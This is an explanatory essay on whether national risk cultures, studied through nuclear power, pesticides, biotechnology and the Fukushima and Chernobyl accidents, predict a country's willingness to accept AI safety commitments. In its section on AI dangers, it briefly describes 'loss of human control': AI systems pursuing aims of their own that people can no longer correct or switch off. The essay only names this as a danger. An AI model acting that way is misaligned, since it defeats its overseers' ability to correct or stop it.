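# How national risk cultures shape willingness to accept AI safety commitments

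## What is a national risk culture, and what is an AI safety commitment?

A national risk culture is a country's lasting public attitudes and institutional habits about which dangers matter and whom to trust to handle them. Social scientists use ideas like this to explain why governments with much the same scientific evidence make opposite choices. Nuclear power is the usual example, since German and French engineers have access to the same reactor physics and accident data. Germany shut its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023, according to the German nuclear safety organisation GRS. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, and in 2022 its government announced plans for six more and said it would consider another eight, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*, a country profile from an industry body.

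An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or company to limit, test, report on or keep human control over AI. A country that learned to fear powerful technology from past disasters might accept limits on AI more readily than a country without such a past. Researchers have little direct evidence on this hypothesis, and most of what they know about national fears comes from studying reactors, crops, chemicals and epidemics.

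### The same science, different rules

The United States and the European Union regulate pesticides in drinking water very differently. US regulators set a separate limit for each pesticide, based on toxicological evidence and a comparison of costs with health benefits. The EU applies one limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to almost every pesticide it approves. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) describes the EU limit as a stand-in for zero. This limit is an example of precaution, which means restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful.

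Europeans have been more cautious than Americans about some dangers and less cautious about others. Jasanoff (2002), in *Citizens At Risk*, points out that the United States gave cancer-causing chemicals a higher priority than European countries did, and acted sooner on airborne lead and on the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer. In January 2001 Britain's House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to endorse the creation of human embryos for research. That July the US House of Representatives voted to ban all cloning, including cloning for therapy. But British shoppers refused genetically modified food, while American shoppers did not. If the term "risk culture" means anything, it describes wariness of particular dangers, so a country's record on nuclear reactors may be a poor guide to how it will treat AI.

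National positions also change. Spain had a plan to close its nuclear plants, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity. In 2024 a representative of a Spanish clean-energy trade association explained the plan to a reporter by pointing to Germany, saying "We are following them." Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reported that conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the general election in late November 2026, which was by no means decided by energy policy. If both accounts are right, imitation helped to sustain a cautious policy, and an election about other issues may end it even if Spanish fear of reactors has not changed.

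### Why people judge the same danger differently

Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, as distinct from its measured harm. Researchers disagree about whether to explain it by the hazard, the person, or the institutions around both.

The psychometric approach starts from the hazard. In an early study described by Clahsen and colleagues, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and others asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and over repeated studies researchers reduced them to a few underlying factors. The two that matter most here are dread (roughly, how catastrophic and uncontrollable the hazard seems) and unfamiliarity. Slovic, a psychologist, presented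 the research programme to a wide scientific audience in *Perception of risk* (1987) and warned that well-intended policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about hazards.

The programme grew partly out of puzzlement at public resistance to nuclear power, whose statistical risk was low. It drew partly on the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event more probable when a vivid image of it comes easily to mind, as it often does after a disaster. The method is still in use. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduced a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, vaccination and nuclear energy.

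The psychometric approach only partly explains differences between countries, though. It can explain why people fear a reactor more than a car. But it can explain why France and Germany differ over reactors only if the French find them less dreadful than the Germans do, and it doesn't explain why they would.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out their cultural theory of risk in 1982. They started from a person's place in society and argued that people fear what threatens their preferred way of organising it. Douglas had earlier studied beliefs about pollution in small societies. In one, people believed that a wife's adultery caused her husband bodily pain. Marriage payments and marital status held that society's ranks in place, so making adultery seem physically dangerous also protected the social order. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that modern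 fears of industry work in much the same way.

They sorted ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how tightly a person belongs to a bounded unit, and "grid" is how far rules and ranks prescribe what that person may do. Crossing the two gives four outlooks:

- **Hierarchical** (strong group, high grid). People value rank and order. They tend to hear a warning about industry as an accusation against those in charge.
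- **Egalitarian** (strong group, low grid). People value solidarity and distrust commerce as a source of inequality, so they readily believe that it does harm.
- **Individualist** (weak group, low grid). People expect to fend for themselves. They play down environmental dangers, because taking them seriously would bring restrictions on business.
- **Fatalist** (weak group, high grid). People live under rules they did not make, with few allies, and see little point in planning.

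The predictions about environmental danger follow the summary by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. Kahan stresses in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that Douglas and Wildavsky thought values shape which dangers we notice at all, not just how we respond to known ones.

How well surveys support this is a statistical question, and researchers have disagreed even about how to measure the outlooks. Comparing countries raises a more basic problem, because every country contains people with all four outlooks. Applying the scheme to nations means assuming that one outlook prevails in each country, or at least among the people who run it. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, doubts that such a simple scheme fits a large organisation, let alone a state. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, she adds that it explains change poorly,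 and asks why German environmentalists eventually stopped rejecting biotechnology outright.

Jasanoff's own account emphasises institutions and how they decide what counts as proof of safety. American agencies have to defend their decisions in court, where a judge can strike down a rule as arbitrary, so they prefer numbers such as a calculated cancer risk or a cost-benefit ratio. British policy has historically relied on senior public servants whose judgement people trusted. German policy depends more on expert committees that represent the main interests in society, and a finding carries weight because the whole committee agreed to it. The same study can therefore settle a question for American regulators but not for German ones. She calls these national ways of establishing public knowledge "civic epistemologies".

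This account explains better than the others why differences last, since laws and procedures preserve them long after the original scare. But as Jasanoff concedes, it risks relying on a concept, "political culture", that many scholars use merely as a name for whatever other explanations fail to explain. Used that way, the concept cannot predict anything.

Some researchers try to measure culture itself numerically. The best-known scores are convenient for statistics, but they began with Geert Hofstede's surveys of one multinational company's employees, conducted in dozens of countries between 1967 and 1973. His uncertainty avoidance score is meant to capture how much a country's people "feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations".

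### From disaster to commitment

Together, these ideas suggest a causal chain. A disaster leaves behind memories, and institutions such as a new regulator or a stricter law. Both keep the public afraid of that danger and of similar ones. Public fear shapes the judgement of elites, meaning the political leaders, officials, senior scientists and company heads who form a country's position. Elites who share the fear, or who answer to people who do, then accept a commitment.

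Each step in the hypothesis could fail. Disasters affect some societies more than others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts rate as minor so often cause strong public concern. They argued that a hazard interacts with psychology, social life and culture, so that a society can amplify a danger or damp it down. France's response to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, for example, was exceptionally muted. Amplified fear can also fade. Clahsen and colleagues cite a study of media alarm over genetically modified food in which people's sense of danger subsided along with the coverage. Their opinion of the benefits stayed low for at least a year, but the hypothesis needs effects that last for decades.

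Institutions may calm people. Around 2000, after the mad cow epidemic and other scares, Britain created at least four advisory bodies to make the science behind decisions about such risks more open and accountable. If reforms like these work, a disaster could leave a country more competent and less afraid. It is unclear whether such a country would sign more agreements or fewer.

Widespread public fear sometimes changes what companies do, but elected governments don't always respond to it. When Greenpeace led protests against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the deep sea, the company agreed to dismantle it on land, which was allegedly the worse option. But Tony Blair's government went on supporting agricultural biotechnology while British consumers were rejecting its products. Madeleine Albright, then US Secretary of State, treated European worries about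 the same technology as a contest between science and fear. Leaders who see public concern as ignorance have little reason to raise it in a negotiation.

A government can believe that a technology is dangerous and still refuse to sign a commitment to restrain itself, because it expects a rival to cheat. It can also sign without fearing the technology, for the sake of its reputation or to restrict a competitor. The next government may take a different view.

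Policy may even shape public attitudes to risk, instead of resulting from them. Some scholars attribute the mildness of French protest against nuclear reactors to France's heavy reliance on them.

A subtler problem is that historical explanations are easy to supply afterwards. Jasanoff thinks German hostility to biotechnology in the 1980s "no doubt" owed something to the Nazi era, which left a distaste for state-sponsored science. This is plausible, but it cites a political catastrophe, whereas one would cite an accident for nuclear power and an economic interest for acid rain. She complains that such explanations give each case its own reason and show no general pattern. Anyone who claims that disasters shape national fears should therefore be able to say in advance which past events count, and then find the same pattern across several technologies.

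The first step in this chain is hard to apply to AI, because there has been no AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to remember. The fear would have to carry over from some other danger.

### What there is to fear, and what there is to sign

Two countries that are equally worried about AI could also want quite different agreements if they have different dangers in mind. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a criminal uses AI to break into computers or a terrorist uses it to help design a pathogen. In an accident, a system fails, for example in a hospital or on a power grid, and causes harm that nobody intended. Loss of human control means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Military escalation is the danger that AI in weapons or command systems speeds up a crisis until leaders have no time to think, or mistakes an exercise for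 an attack.

Commitments differ even more than dangers do. The ranking below runs from the cheapest to the most expensive for the state that accepts them.

| Commitment | What the state undertakes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | To endorse a principle in public, for example that humans should keep control of AI | Very little, apart from embarrassment if it later acts otherwise |
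| Incident channel | To warn another government of a serious AI event over an agreed line | Some secrecy, and the option of hiding an accident |
| Shared testing | To examine AI systems together with other governments, or by common methods | Knowledge of what its systems can do and where they fail |
| Binding limits | To refrain, under law or treaty, from building or using certain systems | Freedom of action, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
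| Inspection | To let outsiders check that it keeps its word | Control over who sees its laboratories, data centres and military sites |

The order is rough. Accepting a binding ban on something no government wants to build is a smaller sacrifice than allowing joint tests of a system that its owner considers secret. The sacrifice also depends on who is signing. A state with no leading AI company gives up little when it accepts limits on the most advanced systems, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence of its fears. Acceptance by the United States or China would be much stronger evidence.

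For this reason, counting signatures on declarations is a weak test of whether risk culture matters. Almost any government can sign one without giving up much. If fear does influence governments, the effect should appear further down the table, among commitments that require a state to give up something it values for safety. How much voters would give up is a separate question, which researchers can study with a conjoint experiment. In this kind of survey, people choose between proposals with randomly varied features, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them.

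Jasanoff's work suggests that shared testing could be hard, whatever it costs, because governments that test together have to agree on what counts as a pass. An American agency that wants a number may not accept a trusted committee's judgment, and a government used to relying on such a committee may not accept a number. During the mad cow scare of 1996, European ministers argued for weeks over how many cattle they would have to cull to make beef safe, even though they were dealing with one disease, inside a common market, and already had shared institutions in Brussels.

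## How much of what people fear does culture explain?

Around 1990 Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, turned cultural theory into a questionnaire. He picked out statements that a hierarchist, an egalitarian or an individualist ought to agree with, for instance that the welfare state destroys individual initiative, and compared people's answers with what worried them. He and Wildavsky reported promising results from California. Other researchers who tried the questionnaire elsewhere got much worse results.

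Researchers usually judge such a test by the share of variance that outlooks explain. Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If outlooks explain 5% of the variance in fear of nuclear waste, knowing someone's outlook lets a researcher guess that person's fear with a typical error about 2.5% smaller than if they guessed the average for everybody. If outlooks explain 20%, the typical error is about 11% smaller.

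### Two theories and a sceptic

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, thought that supporters of the two leading theories of risk perception had overstated how much the theories explain. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996), he estimated that the psychometric approach explains about 20% of the variance in perceived risk and cultural theory about 5%. He argued that each side had fallen for a different statistical illusion.

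In psychometric studies, averaging created the illusion of a strong fit. Suppose a thousand people rate thirty hazards for dread and for risk. Averaging their answers for each hazard cancels out personal disagreements and leaves thirty points close to a straight line. The line helps explain why nuclear power ranks above bicycles, but not why one neighbour fears a reactor and another doesn't. The fit is far worse for individuals, and worse again, perhaps 15%, for how much risk people will tolerate, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. However, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the usual psychometric factors explain differences between individuals better than researchers had supposed.

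Sjöberg thought cultural theorists mistook statistical significance for importance. In a large survey, even a correlation too small to matter is unlikely to be due to chance. He singled out a study by Ellen Peters and Paul Slovic, who wrote that egalitarian views were strongly related to concern about technology. The four correlations behind that claim ranged from −0.22 to 0.02.

Comparing the 5% with the 20% isn't quite fair, though. "How dreadful is this?" and "How risky is this?" are nearly the same question, so the answer to one should predict the answer to the other. Cultural theory tries to predict opinions about reactors from opinions about equality and authority, which is harder.

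The European results may have been poor because the questionnaire was American and didn't work well in Europe. To check, Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, took Dake's original scales back to California and gave them to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno. The respondents rated 51 technological and environmental risks and 36 broader worries about society. On average, the scales explained 3.4% of the variance in the risk ratings and 9.3% in the worries. They explained the most on subjects such as poverty and racial injustice, where a link with egalitarian opinions is to be expected.

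The best predictor of how a person rated one risk was how that person rated all the others. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction with life, this general sensitivity to risk explained 48% of the variance in ratings, and adding the cultural scales raised the figure by less than one percentage point. Some of the sensitivity may be real anxiety, but some is probably a habit of ticking high numbers, which is a serious problem when comparing countries.

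*Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998) used a larger and more representative sample than the 141 churchgoers. It drew on face-to-face interviews from May 1993 with 1,022 people. The interviewers chose them to match the French population by age, sex, occupation and region, and asked them about 20 risks, from nuclear power stations to accidents in the home. The interviews also included 20 of Dake's statements in translation.

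The strongest of the 80 correlations was 0.20, between hierarchical views and fear of terrorism. Cultural outlook explained at most 6.3% of the variance for any risk, and for nuclear power stations it explained 2.8%. Age, sex, class and similar factors explained slightly more, up to 7.8%. The two sets of factors together explained at most 10.6%.

The correlations were weak but mostly in the direction Douglas and Wildavsky predicted. Egalitarians worried more than others about chemical plants, radioactive waste and air pollution. Hierarchists worried about crime and terrorism, which disturb public order. But individualism predicted almost nothing. Egalitarians also worried more about AIDS and alcoholism, which the theory doesn't obviously explain.

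### Is the theory wrong, or the questionnaire?

Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong". Brenot and colleagues more carefully said they were testing Dake's questionnaire, not the theory behind it. Their care was justified, because parts of the questionnaire worked poorly in France. Disagreeing that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights was meant to indicate egalitarianism, but answers to that item had little correlation with answers to most of the other egalitarian items. The scales for hierarchy and individualism, which are supposed to measure rival ways of life, had a correlation of 0.49.

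In answer to such complaints, Sjöberg calculated that correcting for the scales' unreliability would raise the explained share only from 5% to 7%. But that correction accounts for random noise in the answers, not for items that consistently measure the wrong thing, and the French results suggest that some did.

Kahan, who sympathises with the theory, thinks Dake's scales were unfit to test it. A person can score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory then yields no prediction about what that person will fear. Kahan and his collaborators replaced the separate scales with two combined ones, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so that each person has a single position on each. In American samples, answers to the items within each scale correlate well.

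His results look as if they came from a different theory. *Prediction vs. Inference* (2013), a blog post about his methods, quotes an analysis of 1,928 people in which the two scales explained 45% of the variance in an index of environmental fears.

Part of the jump from 5% to 45% surely reflects better scales. But the index also combined answers about global warming, nuclear power, air pollution, fracking and second-hand smoke, which cancels out much of the noise in each. American political camps disagree strongly on these subjects. And several of Kahan's items are about whether government interferes too much or whether regulation is a waste of money, so a person who dislikes environmental regulation can express the same opinion in both the culture scale and the risk index. The 45% fairly describes how Americans divide over contested environmental issues, but it is much weaker evidence of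 how any population judges risk in general.

Kahan's experiments are harder to dismiss in this way, because he and his colleagues controlled what people read. One tested reactions to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which about 80% of Americans at the time knew little or nothing about. Among participants given no information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Among those who first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks, the estimated figures were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. So a survey taken before a technology is widely discussed could find no cultural effect, even if a large one appears a few years later.

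Who makes an argument also affects how people judge a risk. In an experiment with 1,500 Americans on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted cause of cervical cancer, some participants read arguments from invented experts whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. Opinion split most when each expert took the side readers would expect, and the gap narrowed when the experts switched sides.

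Values also seem to explain why white men in American surveys have long rated almost every danger lower than everyone else does. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), a study of 1,800 people by Kahan, Donald Braman and others, found that a minority of white men, those with hierarchical and individualist values, were unusually relaxed about danger and pulled the group's average down.

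None of this shows that culture makes whole countries differ, because Kahan studies conflict within one society. He suspects that his scales would perform poorly if simply translated into Swedish or Portuguese, and he sees no reason why hierarchists in England and America should agree about guns. His version of the theory predicts that people with opposing values will take opposite sides over some risks, but which risks those are depends on each country's history.

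A more recent French study, *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024), used an online survey of 629 people to test whether values influence fear through the features of hazards that psychometric researchers study. In this model, egalitarian values lead a person to see nuclear power as dreadful, costly or a threat to many people, and that impression produces the fear. The data fitted this model for hazards that included nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and coronavirus, though the links varied considerably between hazards.

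If this is right, it was a mistake to treat 5% and 20% as competing results, because some of what researchers attributed to dread began as a difference in values. The model would also explain why the French and German publics might find the same reactor unequally dreadful, which the psychometric account does not. But a survey taken at one moment can't establish the order of events, since someone who already fears reactors, for whatever reason, will probably call them dreadful when asked.

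### From people to countries

Two studies have looked directly for cultural differences between nations. Both used the World Risk Poll, a global survey run by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity.

*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* (Wu and Zhong, 2025) analysed answers from 150,000 people in 142 countries. People in more individualistic countries thought everyday dangers were less likely to harm them, even after accounting for whether people had experienced those dangers.

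This could easily have nothing to do with culture. Individualistic countries tend to be rich, with clean water and reliable ambulances, so their people may be calmer because they are safer. To separate the two explanations, Wu and Zhong studied immigrants and their children, who live in the same conditions as others in their new country but may keep some of the values of the country their family left. If their fears still vary with their culture of origin, their present surroundings can't be the whole cause.

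They found a similar but weaker pattern. It was also weaker when they replaced present-day individualism with a measure of how tightly kinship bound a society in the past. This is the best evidence here that culture has some effect of its own, but the weaker results suggest that a good part of the raw difference between countries has other causes. Immigrants may also never have been typical of the countries they left.

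The second study, *Risk and Culture* (2020), from the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) at the National University of Singapore, averaged more than 95,000 answers by country and compared the averages for 86 countries with Hofstede's cultural scores. People in more individualist countries again perceived less risk on average. But the answers came from the same polling programme that Wu and Zhong used, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. With only 86 countries, it is also hard to separate the six cultural scores from one another and from national income, life expectancy and press freedom.

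The predictors that IPUR reports do not include uncertainty avoidance, though it sounds like the score most likely to predict fear. *Risk Preferences Around the World*, a survey in 53 countries, does include it, but that survey measured how people choose between uncertain gains and losses. People in a country could easily dislike gambles without thinking the world is dangerous, or the reverse.

Results also depend on which risks a study asks about. IPUR's researchers looked at food, water, crime, severe weather, household appliances and mental health. Worry about tap water may be a poor guide to how someone would judge a new technology. The Californians in Sjöberg's study, who rated mostly technological and environmental risks, gave an average rating of 41 out of 100, almost exactly the earlier American figure and considerably higher than the Scandinavian one. Yet the United States has one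 of the highest individualism scores in the world. Either it is an exception, or the link between individualism and lower worry holds only for some kinds of danger.

### Why a weak predictor can still matter

IPUR also found that people perceive more risk if their country scores high on "masculinity", Hofstede's term for a culture that prizes competition and achievement. Men usually perceive less risk than women, but this doesn't contradict IPUR's finding, which compares countries rather than individuals. Using that finding to predict that a competitive man will be fearful would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring individuals' traits from their group's average.

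A national average is a poor guide to any one person because people within a country differ so much. In an invented example, countries A and B have equal populations, and everyone in them has a fear score. Scores in each country follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with an average of 50 in A and 60 in B. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 20 in both.

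The variance inside each country is 20 squared, or 400. Each country's average lies 5 points from the combined average of 55, so the variance between countries is 5 squared, or 25. The total variance is 425, and nationality explains 25/425, or about 6%. If you pick one person at random from each country, the person from calm country A will be more fearful about 36% of the time.

Suppose everyone who scores above 60 wants the technology banned. That would be 31% of people in A and 50% in B, so a referendum on a ban would fail badly in A and be too close to call in B. The gap is proportionally wider among people who score above 80, who are the most likely to march or found a party. They make up about 7% of A and 16% of B.

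Six per cent is close to the best that Dake's scales managed in France. Sjöberg would call that trivial, and for predicting an individual's views it is. Averaging misled psychologists who wanted to understand individuals, but an election roughly averages millions of votes, so the personal differences that swamp a small cultural difference in a survey mostly cancel out in the total.

The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the ten-point difference. The cause could be culture, but it could also be a recent accident, a hostile press or a distrusted regulator. If it were instead a national habit of choosing high numbers on surveys, the difference would disappear in a vote, because ballots don't use a scale of 0 to 100.

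Voters don't negotiate international agreements either, and the fears of the people who do may have different explanations. In the 1980s, Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed American elites, meaning leading figures in fields from the military to the media. According to Sjöberg, two measures of political ideology explained more than 40% of the variance in how dangerous these people thought nuclear power was. When he gave similar ideological scales to his churchgoers, political attitudes explained about 5% of their concern about nuclear energy. He suspected that the elite groups disagreed with each other more than ordinary people do, and that Rothman and Lichter's questions about nuclear risk were partly questions about politics.

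## Did nuclear accidents change what countries feared and what they signed?

France built more than fifty nuclear reactors in about two decades, while American utilities stopped ordering new ones in the late 1970s and didn't start again for some thirty years. *Nuclear power and the public* (Slovic, Flynn and colleagues, 2000) compared the French and American publics, and PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported that many French people had much the same fears of radiation and disaster as Americans. But the French trusted the engineers and officials who controlled the technology, and they thought the country needed it.

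Fearing a technology and rejecting it are therefore separate judgements. Two people can agree that a reactor accident would be dreadful, yet one may vote for the reactor because they think the operator is competent and see no other way to supply enough electricity, while the other may join a blockade because they think the operator lies and gas would work just as well. Both would get the same score on a survey that asked only about risk.

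According to an article in Forum on Physics & Society, a newsletter for American physicists, new nuclear plants in France brought well-paid jobs and profit-sharing grants to nearby towns, and even the powerful Communist Party approved.

A smaller study does not fit this account well. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had argued that the French accepted nuclear power because they trusted an elite bureaucracy. *Perception of Nuclear Energy and Coal in France and the Netherlands* (Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet, 1995) surveyed university scientists and social scientists in both countries by post and received 187 replies. The French academics thought harm more probable than the Dutch did (4.2 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). They also expected more benefits, yet they disliked nuclear power slightly more. Trust doesn't explain the difference, because the two groups rated the credibility of their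 governments' information almost identically. Attitudes to nuclear power correlated more strongly with perceived risk (0.58) than with perceived benefit (0.17).

The French academics were more willing than the Dutch to protest against new plants, but less confident that they could. Wiegman and colleagues suspected that a powerful central government made them feel helpless. A survey mailed to academics can't show what the French public thought, but it raises the possibility that outsiders mistook resignation for acceptance. If so, the French reactors are evidence more of how France is governed than of how the French view risk.

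Recent polls look more like real acceptance. Toluna Harris Interactive's *Les Français et le nucléaire* (2025), commissioned by an industry group and a magazine, found that 75% of French people favoured nuclear electricity, as did 47% of those who felt closest to the Greens. ASNR (2025), the French nuclear safety authority, found that 83% wanted operators to protect their sites against all risks, even very improbable ones. A government that relied only on the second figure would badly misjudge what its voters want.

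### Who changed their minds after Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. News of the accident reached the whole world at once, so researchers could compare how countries reacted.

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) compared 42 countries using a poll that the WIN-Gallup network carried out within a month of the accident. Support for nuclear power fell less where reactors supplied more of the electricity, and more where governments put pressure on the media. It also fell more in countries far from Japan. Kim and colleagues suggested that people there had poorer information, which made fear more likely.

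Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, reanalysed the same poll and disagreed with most of this on statistical grounds. The poll covered 23,331 people but only 41 countries, a small sample for judging what kind of country reacts strongly. They used a multilevel model, which keeps track of which respondents share a country and so reduces the risk of treating a chance pattern as a finding.

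Overall support for nuclear power fell from 51% to 46.5%. The effect of distance reversed, with bigger falls closer to Japan, but leaving out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam removed the effect. Neither press freedom nor reliance on nuclear power made a clear difference to how far support fell. Support fell further in countries building reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia. The largest fall was in Iraq, which had no nuclear power stations.

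Countries did differ in how much they supported nuclear power to begin with. About a fifth of the variation in support was between countries, compared with 6% in the invented example of countries A and B. People in countries with reactors were more favourable both before and after the accident. Latré and colleagues found lasting national differences in support, but little in a country's circumstances that explained how its people reacted to the accident.

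Both studies relied on people's memories of what they had thought before the accident. The pollsters asked about those earlier opinions only after reminding respondents of the accident, which probably exaggerated the change in opinion.

*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by using polls from before and after the accident, covering 1996 to 2016. It measures acceptance as the share in favour among people with an opinion, from 0 to 1. Across 23 countries, the accident lowered acceptance by about 0.09. Most of Kim and colleagues' explanations also fit these data poorly, though acceptance fell less in countries with reactors.

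Bauer and colleagues thought cultural memory was a better explanation. A society that has argued about nuclear power for decades has a stock of images and stories ready when the next accident happens. In the 11 countries with suitable polls, the fall in acceptance after Chernobyl correlated with the fall after Fukushima (0.84). Italy had the largest fall both times.

This is the closest thing in the nuclear research to direct support for a national risk culture, but the sample is only 11 countries, so the 95% margin of error on that correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.96. Volatile opinion could also explain the pattern, since a country where opinion swings sharply after any bad news would show it even if everybody had forgotten Chernobyl. Another of the study's memory measures, the rise in support before 2011, was associated with slightly smaller falls in a broad set of countries but larger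 falls in narrower sets. The underlying polls also asked different questions in different years. In Lithuania, the balance of opinion went from 19 points in favour to 80 points against, probably partly because the question changed.

Other evidence that Bauer and colleagues cite supports a narrower version of the idea. Yamamura (2012), using the WIN-Gallup poll, found that people saw a greater risk of a nuclear accident where there had been technological disasters, but not where there had been natural ones. If that holds up, past disasters affect how people judge new dangers, provided they see the two as similar.

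However, these effects don't always last. Chernobyl reduced acceptance about twice as much as Fukushima did, yet support recovered through the 1990s and 2000s. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania strengthened the case against nuclear power in the United States, but opinion in France and Sweden became more favourable afterwards.

### Policy in Germany, France and Japan

Germany looks like the clearest case of an accident changing policy, though its decision to close its reactors after Fukushima largely restored an earlier plan. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government overturned that plan in the autumn of 2010 by extending the reactors' working lives by 12 years on average. Within days of Fukushima she suspended the oldest reactors, and by the end of June 2011 parliament had voted to close them all by 2022.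 Merkel also had to consider an election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that her party had run for nearly six decades. The vote took place sixteen days after the earthquake, and the Greens did well enough to take over the state's government.

The German public was less united than this suggests. GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011), a poll for the BBC, found that 52% of Germans supported the shutdown. In France, one poll that Ramana (2011) cites found that 57% favoured abandoning nuclear energy. Ramana warns that polls like these asked different questions and aren't strictly comparable. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that Germany closed its reactors and France kept them because Germans were much more afraid that year.

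Germany had a phase-out law to go back to, an established Green party and a good deal of coal, while France had no quick replacement for its reactors. Bauer and colleagues cite research on European energy policy after Fukushima that similarly found an accident changed policy only where several other conditions had made a country ready for change.

France did move a little. President François Hollande, elected in 2012, promised to cut the nuclear share to half, and a 2015 law set 2025 as the deadline. Emmanuel Macron closed Fessenheim, the oldest plant, in 2020, but then changed course, a contrast that the polling company Ifop (2025) called striking. He announced the new reactors in February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and drove energy prices up sharply, and parliament dropped the 50% target the next year. *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* (Echo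 du Mardi, 2023) reported that half of French people in 2022 wanted to keep building plants, up from the previous record of 44% in 2021.

Japan didn't give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. It had 54 reactors before the accident and ran none of them for most of the period from 2012 to 2015. In 2012 a centre-left government planned to abandon nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost the election that December. Its successor dropped the plan and relied instead on a new regulator with stricter rules. In a February 2023 Asahi Shimbun poll, 51% favoured restarting reactors and 42% were opposed, the first majority for restarts in the newspaper's polls since the accident. The government's 2025 energy plan removed an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In January 2026 TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa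 plant, the company's first restart since 2011.

Japan's stricter rules were costly, and some reactors never reopened because of them. So the disaster created a lasting institution, as the causal chain from disaster to commitment requires, but that institution made it easier to use nuclear power again. Germany, about 9,000 kilometres from the accident, closed its plants for good. Friedrich Merz's government, which took office in 2025, stopped resisting equal treatment for nuclear power in EU law, but by then demolition of the German reactors was well under way.

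### What Chernobyl led governments to sign

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away, and that evening the Soviet government admitted there had been an accident.

Governments agreed quickly. On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Nine days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an early-warning system. Experts drafted the text in Vienna in under four weeks that summer. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and came into force in October. It helped that the drafters could start from voluntary guidelines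 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had published in January 1985, and that Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make such rules binding.

The convention covers accidents at any nuclear reactor, at fuel and waste facilities, during the transport and storage of radioactive material, and in some other uses. After such an accident, a government must report what happened, when and where, either directly or through the IAEA, to the countries that may be affected. It must then supply whatever it knows that would help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of radioactive material released, the weather, and the measures taken near the site.

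The convention has large gaps. Governments must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a quantity that could matter for another country's safety. The convention gives no figure for that quantity, so in practice the government that had the accident decides whether it is large enough to report. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily. The convention provides no inspections to detect unreported accidents and no penalty for failing to report one.

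Compliance has been patchy where a government had something to hide or a decision to defend. After Fukushima, Japanese regulators were in touch with the IAEA within hours. But in April 2011 TEPCO released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. No government reported an accident. A large group of European scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and concluded that the Mayak reprocessing plant was the probable source. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source.

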